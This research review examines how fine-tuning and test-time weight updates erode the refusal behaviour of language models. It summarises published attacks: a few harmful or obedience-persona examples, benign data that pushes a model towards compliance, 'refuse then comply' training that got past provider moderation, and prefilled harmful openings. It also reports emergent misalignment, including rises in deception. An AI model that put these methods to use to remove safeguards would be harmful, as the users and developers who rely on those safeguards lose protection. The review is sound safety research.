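# Does safety training survive when a language model updates its weights during use?

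## Models that keep learning while in use, and what safety training gives them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. Normally, a developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and the weights then stay the same until the next version. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, call this the "train then deploy" paradigm and treat it as a limitation. Their method is one of a growing number that keep changing a model's weights while people use it, with the text those people supply steering the changes.

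The same weights store the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so updating them to make the model better at a puzzle or a medical question may also change that tendency.

### Where a refusal comes from

Most training of language models rests on one quantity, the next-token loss. The developer takes a text, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

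L(x; θ) = − Σ log p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here x is the text and θ stands for all the weights together. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is high where the text surprised the model. Calculus then yields the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

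θ′ = θ − η ∇L(x; θ)

The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move in each update. The model then assigns a slightly higher probability to the text used in that update, and usually to similar text.

Pre-training repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The result can continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. Post-training comes afterwards and is much smaller. In it the developer teaches the model to act as an assistant, by training on model answers, by rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer, or by some mixture. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep within its developer's rules. A refusal is simply an answer that declines, and inside the model it has no special standing. Safety training has made declining more probable than complying when the request is of a certain kind, and those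 probabilities come out of the same weights as everything else the model writes. (Many providers also run separate filters on what goes in and what comes out. Those sit outside the model, and a change to its weights does not touch them.)

Safety testing before release assumes that the model's weights will stay fixed. Testers give the finished model a large set of harmful requests, often disguised, and count how many it answers. The count helps predict how the model will respond to later users' requests because the weights will be the same. Research on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals, makes the same assumption. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that this research has let the attacker choose only the input. Once use changes the weights, the model that answers is no longer the one that was tested.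 Post-update alignment means that the updated model still behaves safely.

### Test-time training as an operator

Changing some of a model's weights during use, by gradient steps on the input or on data supplied with it, goes by the name of test-time training. Antonelli and colleagues write it as an operator, a rule that takes old weights and some text and returns new weights:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

D is the adaptation data, and λ represents the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The model then answers with θ′ instead of θ. In the standard version, the software restores θ after the answer is complete.

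The idea is older than language models. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trace it to work in the 1990s on "local" and "transductive" learning, in which a system refines itself after seeing the case it has to judge. Computer-vision researchers revived it around 2020 for images unlike those in the training set. Akyürek and colleagues also warn that the name now covers two related methods. They use it for explicit gradient steps on an ordinary model. Other researchers use it for layers whose internal memory is a small set of weights that the layer rewrites with each stretch of text, so that updating is part of how the model processes text. Both methods fit the formula above, but they raise different practical problems.

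The methods differ in three ways that help in comparing their effects on refusals. The first is the text that drives the update, which may be the prompt alone, example question-and-answer pairs supplied with the prompt, or answers the model has produced itself. Users have more control over the update when they supply example pairs, because they choose the answers the model will learn to give. If they supply only a prompt, they choose the subject and the loss determines the rest.

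Methods also differ in which weights they update. An update can change all the weights, or it can leave the original ones fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two long, thin tables to a large square table of weights. If the square table is 4,096 numbers wide and the thin tables are 16 wide, the thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, under one per cent of the square table's 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The specially built layers just mentioned update only their fast weights, which the model rewrites as it reads, and keep the remaining slow weights as training left them.

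Finally, updates differ in how long they last. Some are discarded after one answer, and the weights return to their previous values. Others persist into later turns of the conversation, later sessions or other users' sessions. Discarding an update limits any damage to one answer, though one harmful answer may be all an attacker wants. When updates persist, small changes can add up, and one person's text can affect the answers someone else gets.

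### What the methods are for

All of this takes computing time and complicates a service, but on some tasks the gains are large. Akyürek and colleagues tested a method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which two to seven pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The method builds a small training set from the examples in one puzzle. It hides each example in turn and has the model predict it from the others, then creates more training material by shuffling the order of the examples and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. A few gradient steps on this set produce an adapter for that puzzle alone. On 80 puzzles, a one-billion-weight model already fine-tuned on similar synthetic puzzles went from solving 5% to solving 29%. An eight-billion-weight model solved 53.0% of the full public validation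 set of 400 puzzles.

Comparisons within that study show that the gain came from fitting the model closely to each puzzle. The method solved 55% fewer puzzles when the team left out the flipped and rotated copies, and 24% fewer when a single adapter was shared across all puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the gain was smaller, from 50.5% to 57.8%, and the shared adapter did better than separate ones. The baseline there was the same model with the same ten examples in its prompt, so the improvement goes beyond what the model could learn from reading them.

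Example pairs with known answers are a luxury, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, do without them. Their method, TLM, trains on users' questions as they arrive. It lowers the model's perplexity on them, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss. It is not obvious why getting better at predicting questions should improve the answers, and the argument they give is worth following because it applies to any update driven by a prompt. Let x be the question and y the right answer. After one small step on x, the log-probability of y changes by approximately

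η × ⟨∇ log p(x), ∇ log p(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way. In that case, a training step that makes the question more probable also makes the answer more probable. Hu and colleagues measured the product on 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs and found it non-negative in 98.75% of them. They report an improvement of at least 20% over the original models on their tests of specialist knowledge, which cover geography, agriculture, medicine and finance. The updates go into an adapter that carries over from one batch to the next, so earlier users' questions affect the model that later users get.

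Their measurement used ordinary questions with correct answers, but the formula applies to any y, including a refusal or a harmful answer. The training objective does not measure whether the model still refuses requests it used to refuse.

Reinforcement learning during use takes its training signal from the model's own output. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the software rewards the answers that agree with the majority. In a survey of the uses that an attacker might exploit, Antonelli and colleagues say this family of methods brings significant gains on complex tasks.

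Layers that update their weights as they process text address a different problem, the difficulty of handling long documents. A standard model keeps an entire document in its context, the text it can use while answering, and the computation this requires grows with the square of the document's length. Fast weights let a model compress earlier text into a store of fixed size. Feng and colleagues added such updating to an existing model with four billion weights, using relatively little compute for further training, and improved its performance on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

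| Use | Text that drives the update | Weights that change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot test-time training (Akyürek and colleagues) | Example pairs supplied with the task | An adapter, by default one per task | One task |
| Learning from user queries (Hu and colleagues) | The prompts themselves | One adapter | Carries over from batch to batch |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | The model's own answers | All weights or an adapter | Usually a whole run of questions |
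| Long-context layers (Feng and colleagues) | The text as the model reads it | Fast weights | The length of the text |

### Measuring what an update does to refusals

Researchers studying refusals mostly report one of two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, or the share of its sampled answers to them that comply. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer complies. Because a model samples its words at random, it can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next, so researchers also report ASR@10, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten sampled answers complies.

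The share of answers that comply and ASR@10 can differ widely. Suppose that 10% of all answers comply. If the same five requests out of fifty succeed on every try and the others never do, ASR@10 is also 10%. If every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, ASR@10 is about 65%. The argument for preferring ASR@10, the stricter figure, is that an attacker can ask again, but a high ASR@10 does not mean that the model usually complies. Sample size matters too. The main test set of Antonelli and colleagues has 50 requests, so a rise from 2% to 4% is a difference of one request.

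Updating the weights can also cause the judge model to mislabel outputs as harmful. After several gradient steps on a short piece of text, a model may produce gibberish or repeat an agreeable opening phrase without adding any content. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 of these outputs from their own experiments, and their standard judge marked every one as harmful. Adding them to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled answers lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. Using a second model to check whether an answer had any substance raised accuracy to 92.3%, and the team counts an attack as successful only when the answer is both harmful and passes this check. Studies without such a check may overstate the damage to safety training.

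Neither number means much without a frozen control, which is the same model given the same inputs with updating switched off. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the updates. When an update uses example pairs, "the same inputs" can mean either the request alone or the request with the pairs in the prompt. Antonelli and colleagues report the first kind of control, in rows labelled "No TTT". The second kind would also show whether the pairs affect the model through the weight updates or would have had the same effect in the prompt. The control is harder to arrange for layers that update as they process text, because switching off the updates may remove part of the model's memory along with any effect on its refusals.

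### What is in service as of December 2026

No major provider is publicly known to update a model's weights for an individual user or session, though a company could do so without announcing it. Providers do advertise memory features. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes ChatGPT as remembering details about its users and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as taking notes on their preferences and feedback. Such notes don't require updating the weights, because the software saves them as text and includes them in the model's input later.

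Customers who want changed weights have had to use fine-tuning services, which train a model further on data that the customer uploads. Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated interface for test-time training in May 2026. They used Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that trains LoRA adapters and lets the customer set the learning rate, adapter size and number of steps. Other researchers had already used Tinker to run test-time training for ordinary purposes. A service that allows short training runs and immediate sampling from the result can therefore be used for test-time training.

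OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out customers' ability to fine-tune its models. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost this ability on 7 May 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the rest will lose it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

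Startups are pushing hardest for models whose weights keep changing. Fortune (2026) reported on Adaption Labs, whose co-founder Sara Hooker expects progress to come from systems that adapt cheaply to the task at hand, and on Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, who is also interested in continuous learning. Engram is closer to a product. Quartz (2026) reported that it launched in June with $98 million in funding and with Microsoft, Notion and the legal-software firm Harvey as early partners. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists the Microsoft 365 work as a pilot and the projects with Notion and Harvey as in development. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, described training a separate model for each team on its documents, conversations and feedback,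 mostly using adapters. Biderman estimated that this could cut token use by up to a hundredfold, since a model that has learned how a company works need not reread its files. That is a vendor's estimate, but it explains the commercial interest. Engram needs direct access to the weights, so it finds open models easiest to work with. Biderman also said that the leading laboratories treat continual learning as "more of a product kind of effort right now".

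Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, provides the clearest case of use feeding back into weights at scale. It turns users' behaviour into a reward signal for its Composer model and produces a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights, every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's description of the system to March 2026. The updates persist, and users share the resulting model. Each update passes through Cursor's own pipeline, so the company can test the new weights before releasing them. When a model instead updates between a prompt and its answer, any such test has to fit into the seconds while the user waits.

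## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Most of what researchers know about how weight changes affect refusals comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer or customer trains a finished model further on chosen questions and answers before deploying it. Fine-tuning computes weight updates the same way test-time training does, though its loss usually covers only the answers. Updates during use tend to be small, so the number of examples and steps in a fine-tuning experiment matters as much as the results.

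Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests for three reasons, which studies often don't distinguish. The data may contain harmful answers that the model learns to imitate. The model may overfit to a few texts and answer everything else in the same rigid way. Or the data may consist of willing answers to ordinary requests, which push the model towards compliance in general.

### Ten examples and five gradient steps

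Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on openly harmful answers, on harmless examples that taught a new identity, and on ordinary instruction data. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The team tested both on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the percentages below are the share of answers that scored 5.

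Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful pairs raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2. The Llama-2 run took five gradient steps, and the GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents. With 100 pairs, the share reached 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% in Llama-2. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so what the models learned generalized beyond the training examples.

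The identity-shifting set also had ten examples, none with harmful content. They showed the model taking on a persona devoted to obedience and answering everyday requests in that voice. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten passes over the data, and from 0% to 72.1% in Llama-2 after five. The original models gave no harmful answers even with the same persona instructions in their prompts, so the increase came from the weight updates.

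The harmless fine-tuning data came from public instruction sets such as Alpaca, which holds 52,000 everyday instructions with answers, and Dolly, a similar collection of about 15,000. One pass over Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly caused a somewhat smaller increase. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, but extra passes did not always do so. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

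### Which harmless examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples are worse than others. They relied on the same comparison of gradients as Hu and colleagues: a harmless example could teach a model to give harmful answers if its gradient points the same way as theirs. The team scored each candidate as

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

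Here g(z) is the candidate's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for a few harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average gradient for the same requests with safe answers.

In experiments by He et al., Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 66.5% of 520 test requests after 25 steps of training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, chosen for their high scores on a method that compared the model's gradients. A related method that compared the model's internal states instead produced a rate of 71.0%. The rate was 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 3.8% after training on the 100 lowest-scoring ones. Training on 100 openly harmful pairs produced a rate of 65.8%, about 50 points higher than the random harmless set but similar to the carefully chosen harmless examples.

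The score did not work without the subtraction. When the team ranked Alpaca examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100. The most damaging examples moved the model away from refusing as well as towards harmful answers, which fits a general push towards compliance. Many of them were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Compliant answers to "how to" requests also naturally take the form of numbered lists, but this resemblance alone does not prove that the format caused the damage.

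Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, likewise broke the safety training of seven models with 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets. But selection may matter less on newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on the 100 examples ranked as conflicting least with safety training, by a method based on He and colleagues' work, still raised the ASR to 52.7%. The experiment used the same number of examples, passes and steps as the earlier study, but a different model, test requests and judging criterion, so the gap between 13% and 75% for random examples can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

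Guo and colleagues' full update seems to have disturbed much more than refusals. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When the team trained an adapter on 100 examples instead, the MMLU score was 68.2% and the ASR was 2.4%, lower than before training.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked at the size of each example's gradient. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 Dolly examples in three passes. Examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 15.1%, random examples raised it to 9.8%, and those with mid-sized gradients raised it only to 4.9%. The large gradients came mostly from short-answer tasks, where the model would have written at length but the training data gave a few words. Lists and mathematics don't fit that description well, so the direction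 of a gradient and its size may pick out different troublesome examples.

Some older figures also overstate the damage because researchers searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as compliance. That method raises the 71.0% result for Llama-2 to 94.6%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on their style.

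### Overfitting

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) attributes the identity-shifting result to overfitting on repetitive examples, rather than to the model learning obedience. Xie and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2. In the original order, the ten examples began with five near-identical statements of obedience, and the attack success rate was 78%. Shuffling the examples reduced it to as little as 8%, although their meaning was unchanged. Rewriting the five statements in more varied language also weakened the attack, and making them identical strengthened it.

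They then tested overfitting with ten harmless questions. They first trained the model to decline all ten in the same words, until it declined everything. Then they trained it on normal, helpful answers to the same questions. Across ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the attack success rate averaged 94.8%, close to the 97.3% from training on openly harmful data. Training an adapter was less effective than full training but more effective than several other attacks they tried.

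Skipping the first stage, which overfits the model to a single refusal, lowered Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) from 92.6% to 4.4%, and most other models fell to similarly low rates. Training on ten ordinary helpful answers therefore did little to a model that had not been overfitted. After overfitting, the model was so sensitive to further training that the same ten answers broadly removed its refusals.

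*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a successful replication on small instruction-tuned models, using tens of passes over ten short texts. Models that started with stronger safety training seemed to keep more of their refusals. Normal fine-tuning is far less repetitive, so the experiment shows what overfitting can do rather than what customers' fine-tuning usually does.

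### The opening words and the rest of the answer

A push towards compliance often acts on the first sentence of an answer. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, split the probability of a harmful answer to a harmful request accordingly:

P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

"Refusal" here means that the answer opens by declining. Llama-3-8B-Instruct opened that way 90.7% of the time. Nearly all of the model's protection came from how its answers began. It produced harmful content in only 3.7% of cases when forced to open with a refusal, compared with 87% without that opening.

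They then trained the model on one pass through 5,000 harmless examples whose answers all began with cheerful agreement. The share of answers opening with a refusal fell to 13%, and the ASR rose from 8.7% to 56%. When the model was forced to open with a refusal, harmful content still followed in only 3% of cases. Examples modelled on the identity-shifting set gave an ASR of 73%, or 5% after a forced refusal. This training comes close to isolating a push towards compliance, because the answers varied apart from their openings and the model saw each only once, which leaves less room for overfitting, and the content was no more harmful than the public dataset it came from.

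Kazdan and colleagues' own attack targeted the text after the opening refusal. They trained models to decline harmless requests on safety grounds and then fulfil them anyway, which taught the models that they could comply after refusing. Llama-3 still opened with a refusal 85.7% of the time, but harmful content followed a forced refusal in 65% of cases. One pass through 1,000 examples raised the attack success rate from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the team a bug bounty. Checking only the first sentence of each answer would therefore miss some of the damage that harmless-looking training can do.

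In their GPT-4o experiments, fine-tuning on the harmless, unaltered dataset lowered the ASR to 4.3%. The team suspects that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. If so, the tuning may have made the model itself less safe without the test showing it.

### Narrow bad data with broad effects

Fine-tuning on harmful content can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in 2025 after training GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code with vulnerable answers. That study reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*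 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

These experiments mostly score answers to open questions rather than count refusals of harmful requests. They still help separate the effect of the training content from the effect of training itself, because researchers can use the same recipe to train on insecure code and on secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made this comparison on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. The Qwen models received adapters through Tinker, the service that Antonelli and colleagues used for test-time training.

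It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it on GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but also cites work that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Among the open models it tested, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment, though the paper notes that they may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Its title suggests overtraining as a cause, so it is still disputed how much of the effect comes from the content of the training data and how much from excessive training.

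Mixing in harmless data does not reliably fix the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, looked aligned on standard questions at every mixture, but it misbehaved when given a system prompt about coding, and misbehaved more when the share of insecure code was higher. A test can miss a change that only appears in contexts resembling the training data.

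### When harmless training leaves refusals alone

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of fine-tuning on harmless data. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including the Qwen3 family and Gemma 3. Most were made by training an adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

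How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the adapters for seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals within a few percentage points of where they started. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate, for instance, rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after training on instruction data, but stayed at or below 1.4% after mathematics or medicine. No dataset contained harmful answers, and all the adapter runs used the same training recipe. The most likely explanation is that general instruction data teaches a model to comply with whatever it is asked, whereas a mathematics set teaches one narrow task.

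However, fine-tuning on mathematics weakened refusals by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Repeating a run with a different random seed could shift the result by as much as 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same mathematics dataset in Llama-3.1-8B, while Cao and colleagues found that it did not harm that model. So finding no harm from a dataset under one training recipe is weak evidence that the dataset is safe.

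In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared training on the same tasks with and without harmful data. They first taught the untuned Llama-2 base model to refuse, using 10,000 examples. They then trained adapters for three passes over the data, about 3,000 steps for the first two tasks below and 6,000 for code. They repeated this training with harmful answers making up a tenth of the data.

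| Task | ASR after harmless data | ASR with 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Harmful content caused almost all of the damage in the film-review task, while most of the damage in the mathematics task occurred without it. The mathematics result is far worse than in most of Cao and colleagues' runs, but the training was 15 times longer and the model had received much less safety training. The film-review task also complicates the finding about short answers, since its one-word labels did little harm by themselves.

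All of the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers maintains safety guardrails. This method rewards the model's own correct answers, so it need not train the model to imitate someone else's wording.

### From fine-tuning to updates during use

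The number of gradient steps doesn't reliably predict how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. The step counts below are calculated from the amount of data, the batch size and the number of passes. The compliance figures come from different test sets and judges.

| Training | Examples | Steps | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-2 (Qi and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
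| Selected harmless answers, Llama-2 (He and colleagues) | 100 | 25 | 0% → 71.0% |
| Random harmless answers, Llama-3.1, all weights (Guo and colleagues) | 100 | 25 | 6.2% → 75.4% |
| Harmless answers, Llama-3.1, adapter (Guo and colleagues) | 100 | About 20 | 6.2% → 2.4% |
| Harmless answers, Llama-3.1, adapter (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 | About 780 | 6.2% → 44.8% |
| All of Alpaca, Llama-2 (Qi and colleagues) | 52,000 | About 400 | 0.3% → 16.1% |

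Test-time training can easily run for five steps, so keeping an update short doesn't ensure safety when the data is harmful. For harmless data, the adapter results are the closest match to test-time training, because Akyürek and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both train adapters. A short run did no damage in Guo and colleagues' experiment. But in the adapter runs where Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals, compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 steps.

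The amount of data is harder to compare, because these fine-tuning experiments used at least ten examples, while an update during use may have only one prompt. Repeated steps on so little text can cause overfitting, particularly when the software makes many variations of a few examples, as few-shot test-time training does. The loss can also differ. Fine-tuning usually trains on answers, and willing answers push a model towards compliance. A method that trains only on users' questions has no such answers to learn from, so the figures for instruction data may not apply to it.

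Fine-tuning also gives the provider time to inspect a customer's data. In 2023 OpenAI's service accepted 100 openly harmful training pairs from Qi and colleagues, although GPT-4 could recognise every one as harmful. By the time Kazdan and colleagues ran their experiments, the service blocked such data but still accepted their harmless-looking examples. With test-time training, a user can supply the data moments before the answer and aim it at one particular request. The fine-tuning studies mostly measured how far damage spreads to requests outside the training data, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than a single chosen answer.

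A fine-tuned model keeps its new weights, so these results are most relevant to persistent updates. Bach and colleagues trained adapters on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to an average of 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate varied widely between stages, so a test after one update could be misleading about the model after the next.

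## Why a few gradient steps can undo a refusal

Kazdan and colleagues found that Llama-3's safety depended mostly on how its answers began. This suggests that a little training can undo a refusal because safety training may have changed very little in the model. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing models token by token and examining the internal activity that precedes a refusal. A third approach uses gradients to predict what each update will do. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions and rest on different kinds of evidence.

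### Safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, the versions that exist before post-training. They gave both models the same harmful answers and measured how far their predictions differed at each token, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

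D(k) = Σ p_chat(w) log [p_chat(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every token w that could come at position k, given the request and the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the two models give each token the same probability. In both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

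The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

Two further experiments support this reading. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the team made its answers begin with an apology and "I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, so starting with a refusal was nearly enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama-2 chat model went on to give harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it supplied the first forty.

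The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

In the same study, fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful question-answer pairs raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens of the training answers, and the model's predictions also changed most there.

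To test whether those tokens mattered, the team changed the training objective so that, for the first five tokens of each answer, the training signal shrank as the model's predictions moved away from the original model's. The new objective constrained later tokens much less.

| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2 | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, first five tokens restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% |
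| Identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The restrained models learned to summarise and write database queries almost as well as the others, though they gained less on mathematics. This experiment is the best evidence for the token-depth account because it tests an intervention and covers both harmful and harmless data. The evidence from harmless data depends on Llama-2, because Gemma's refusals barely weakened under ordinary training on those three datasets, which left the restraint almost nothing to prevent.

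### How fixed is the shallowness?

Later papers disagree about whether shallow alignment is unavoidable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to next-token training in general. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes a signal only from its own term.

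*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason. A base model that has read "I'm sorry, but I can't" already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, and training on text that a model predicts well changes it little. For a single token with probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 0.01 but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. Lyu and colleagues prove that safety training stays concentrated on the opening if the base model is nearly certain of every later token. That condition is idealised, since in their measurements the probabilities rise sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5.

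Other results show that the details of safety training matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a standard method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but presented the pairs in a staged order. The resulting models suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. Qi and colleagues deepened Llama-2's safety training by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Attacks that supplied forty harmful tokens then succeeded in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety training.

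A model can also make its decision later than the opening of its output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the conversation before replying. Its predictions differed from those of an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, most of all near the token that states the decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so the model still relied heavily on a few tokens, but these came later in the output.

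Depth also doesn't explain failures in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. In both Llama-2 and Gemma 2, more than 75% of continuations were harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. Training on harmful openings, as in the deepening experiment, reduced the rate to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the passage, while training on insertions at arbitrary points reduced it to 6% or less. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, of which a bad opening is one case.

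The token-depth account implies that a weight update need only make a compliant opening more likely than a refusal, because the model already tends to continue a response the way it began. This explains why so few steps are needed, but not why updating on a particular text would change the opening.

### A direction inside the model

A model processes each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which each layer reads and adds to. Geometrically, the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

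r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They took the activations from the tokens that follow the user's message and mark the start of the assistant's turn, which gave one candidate for each token and layer. They kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

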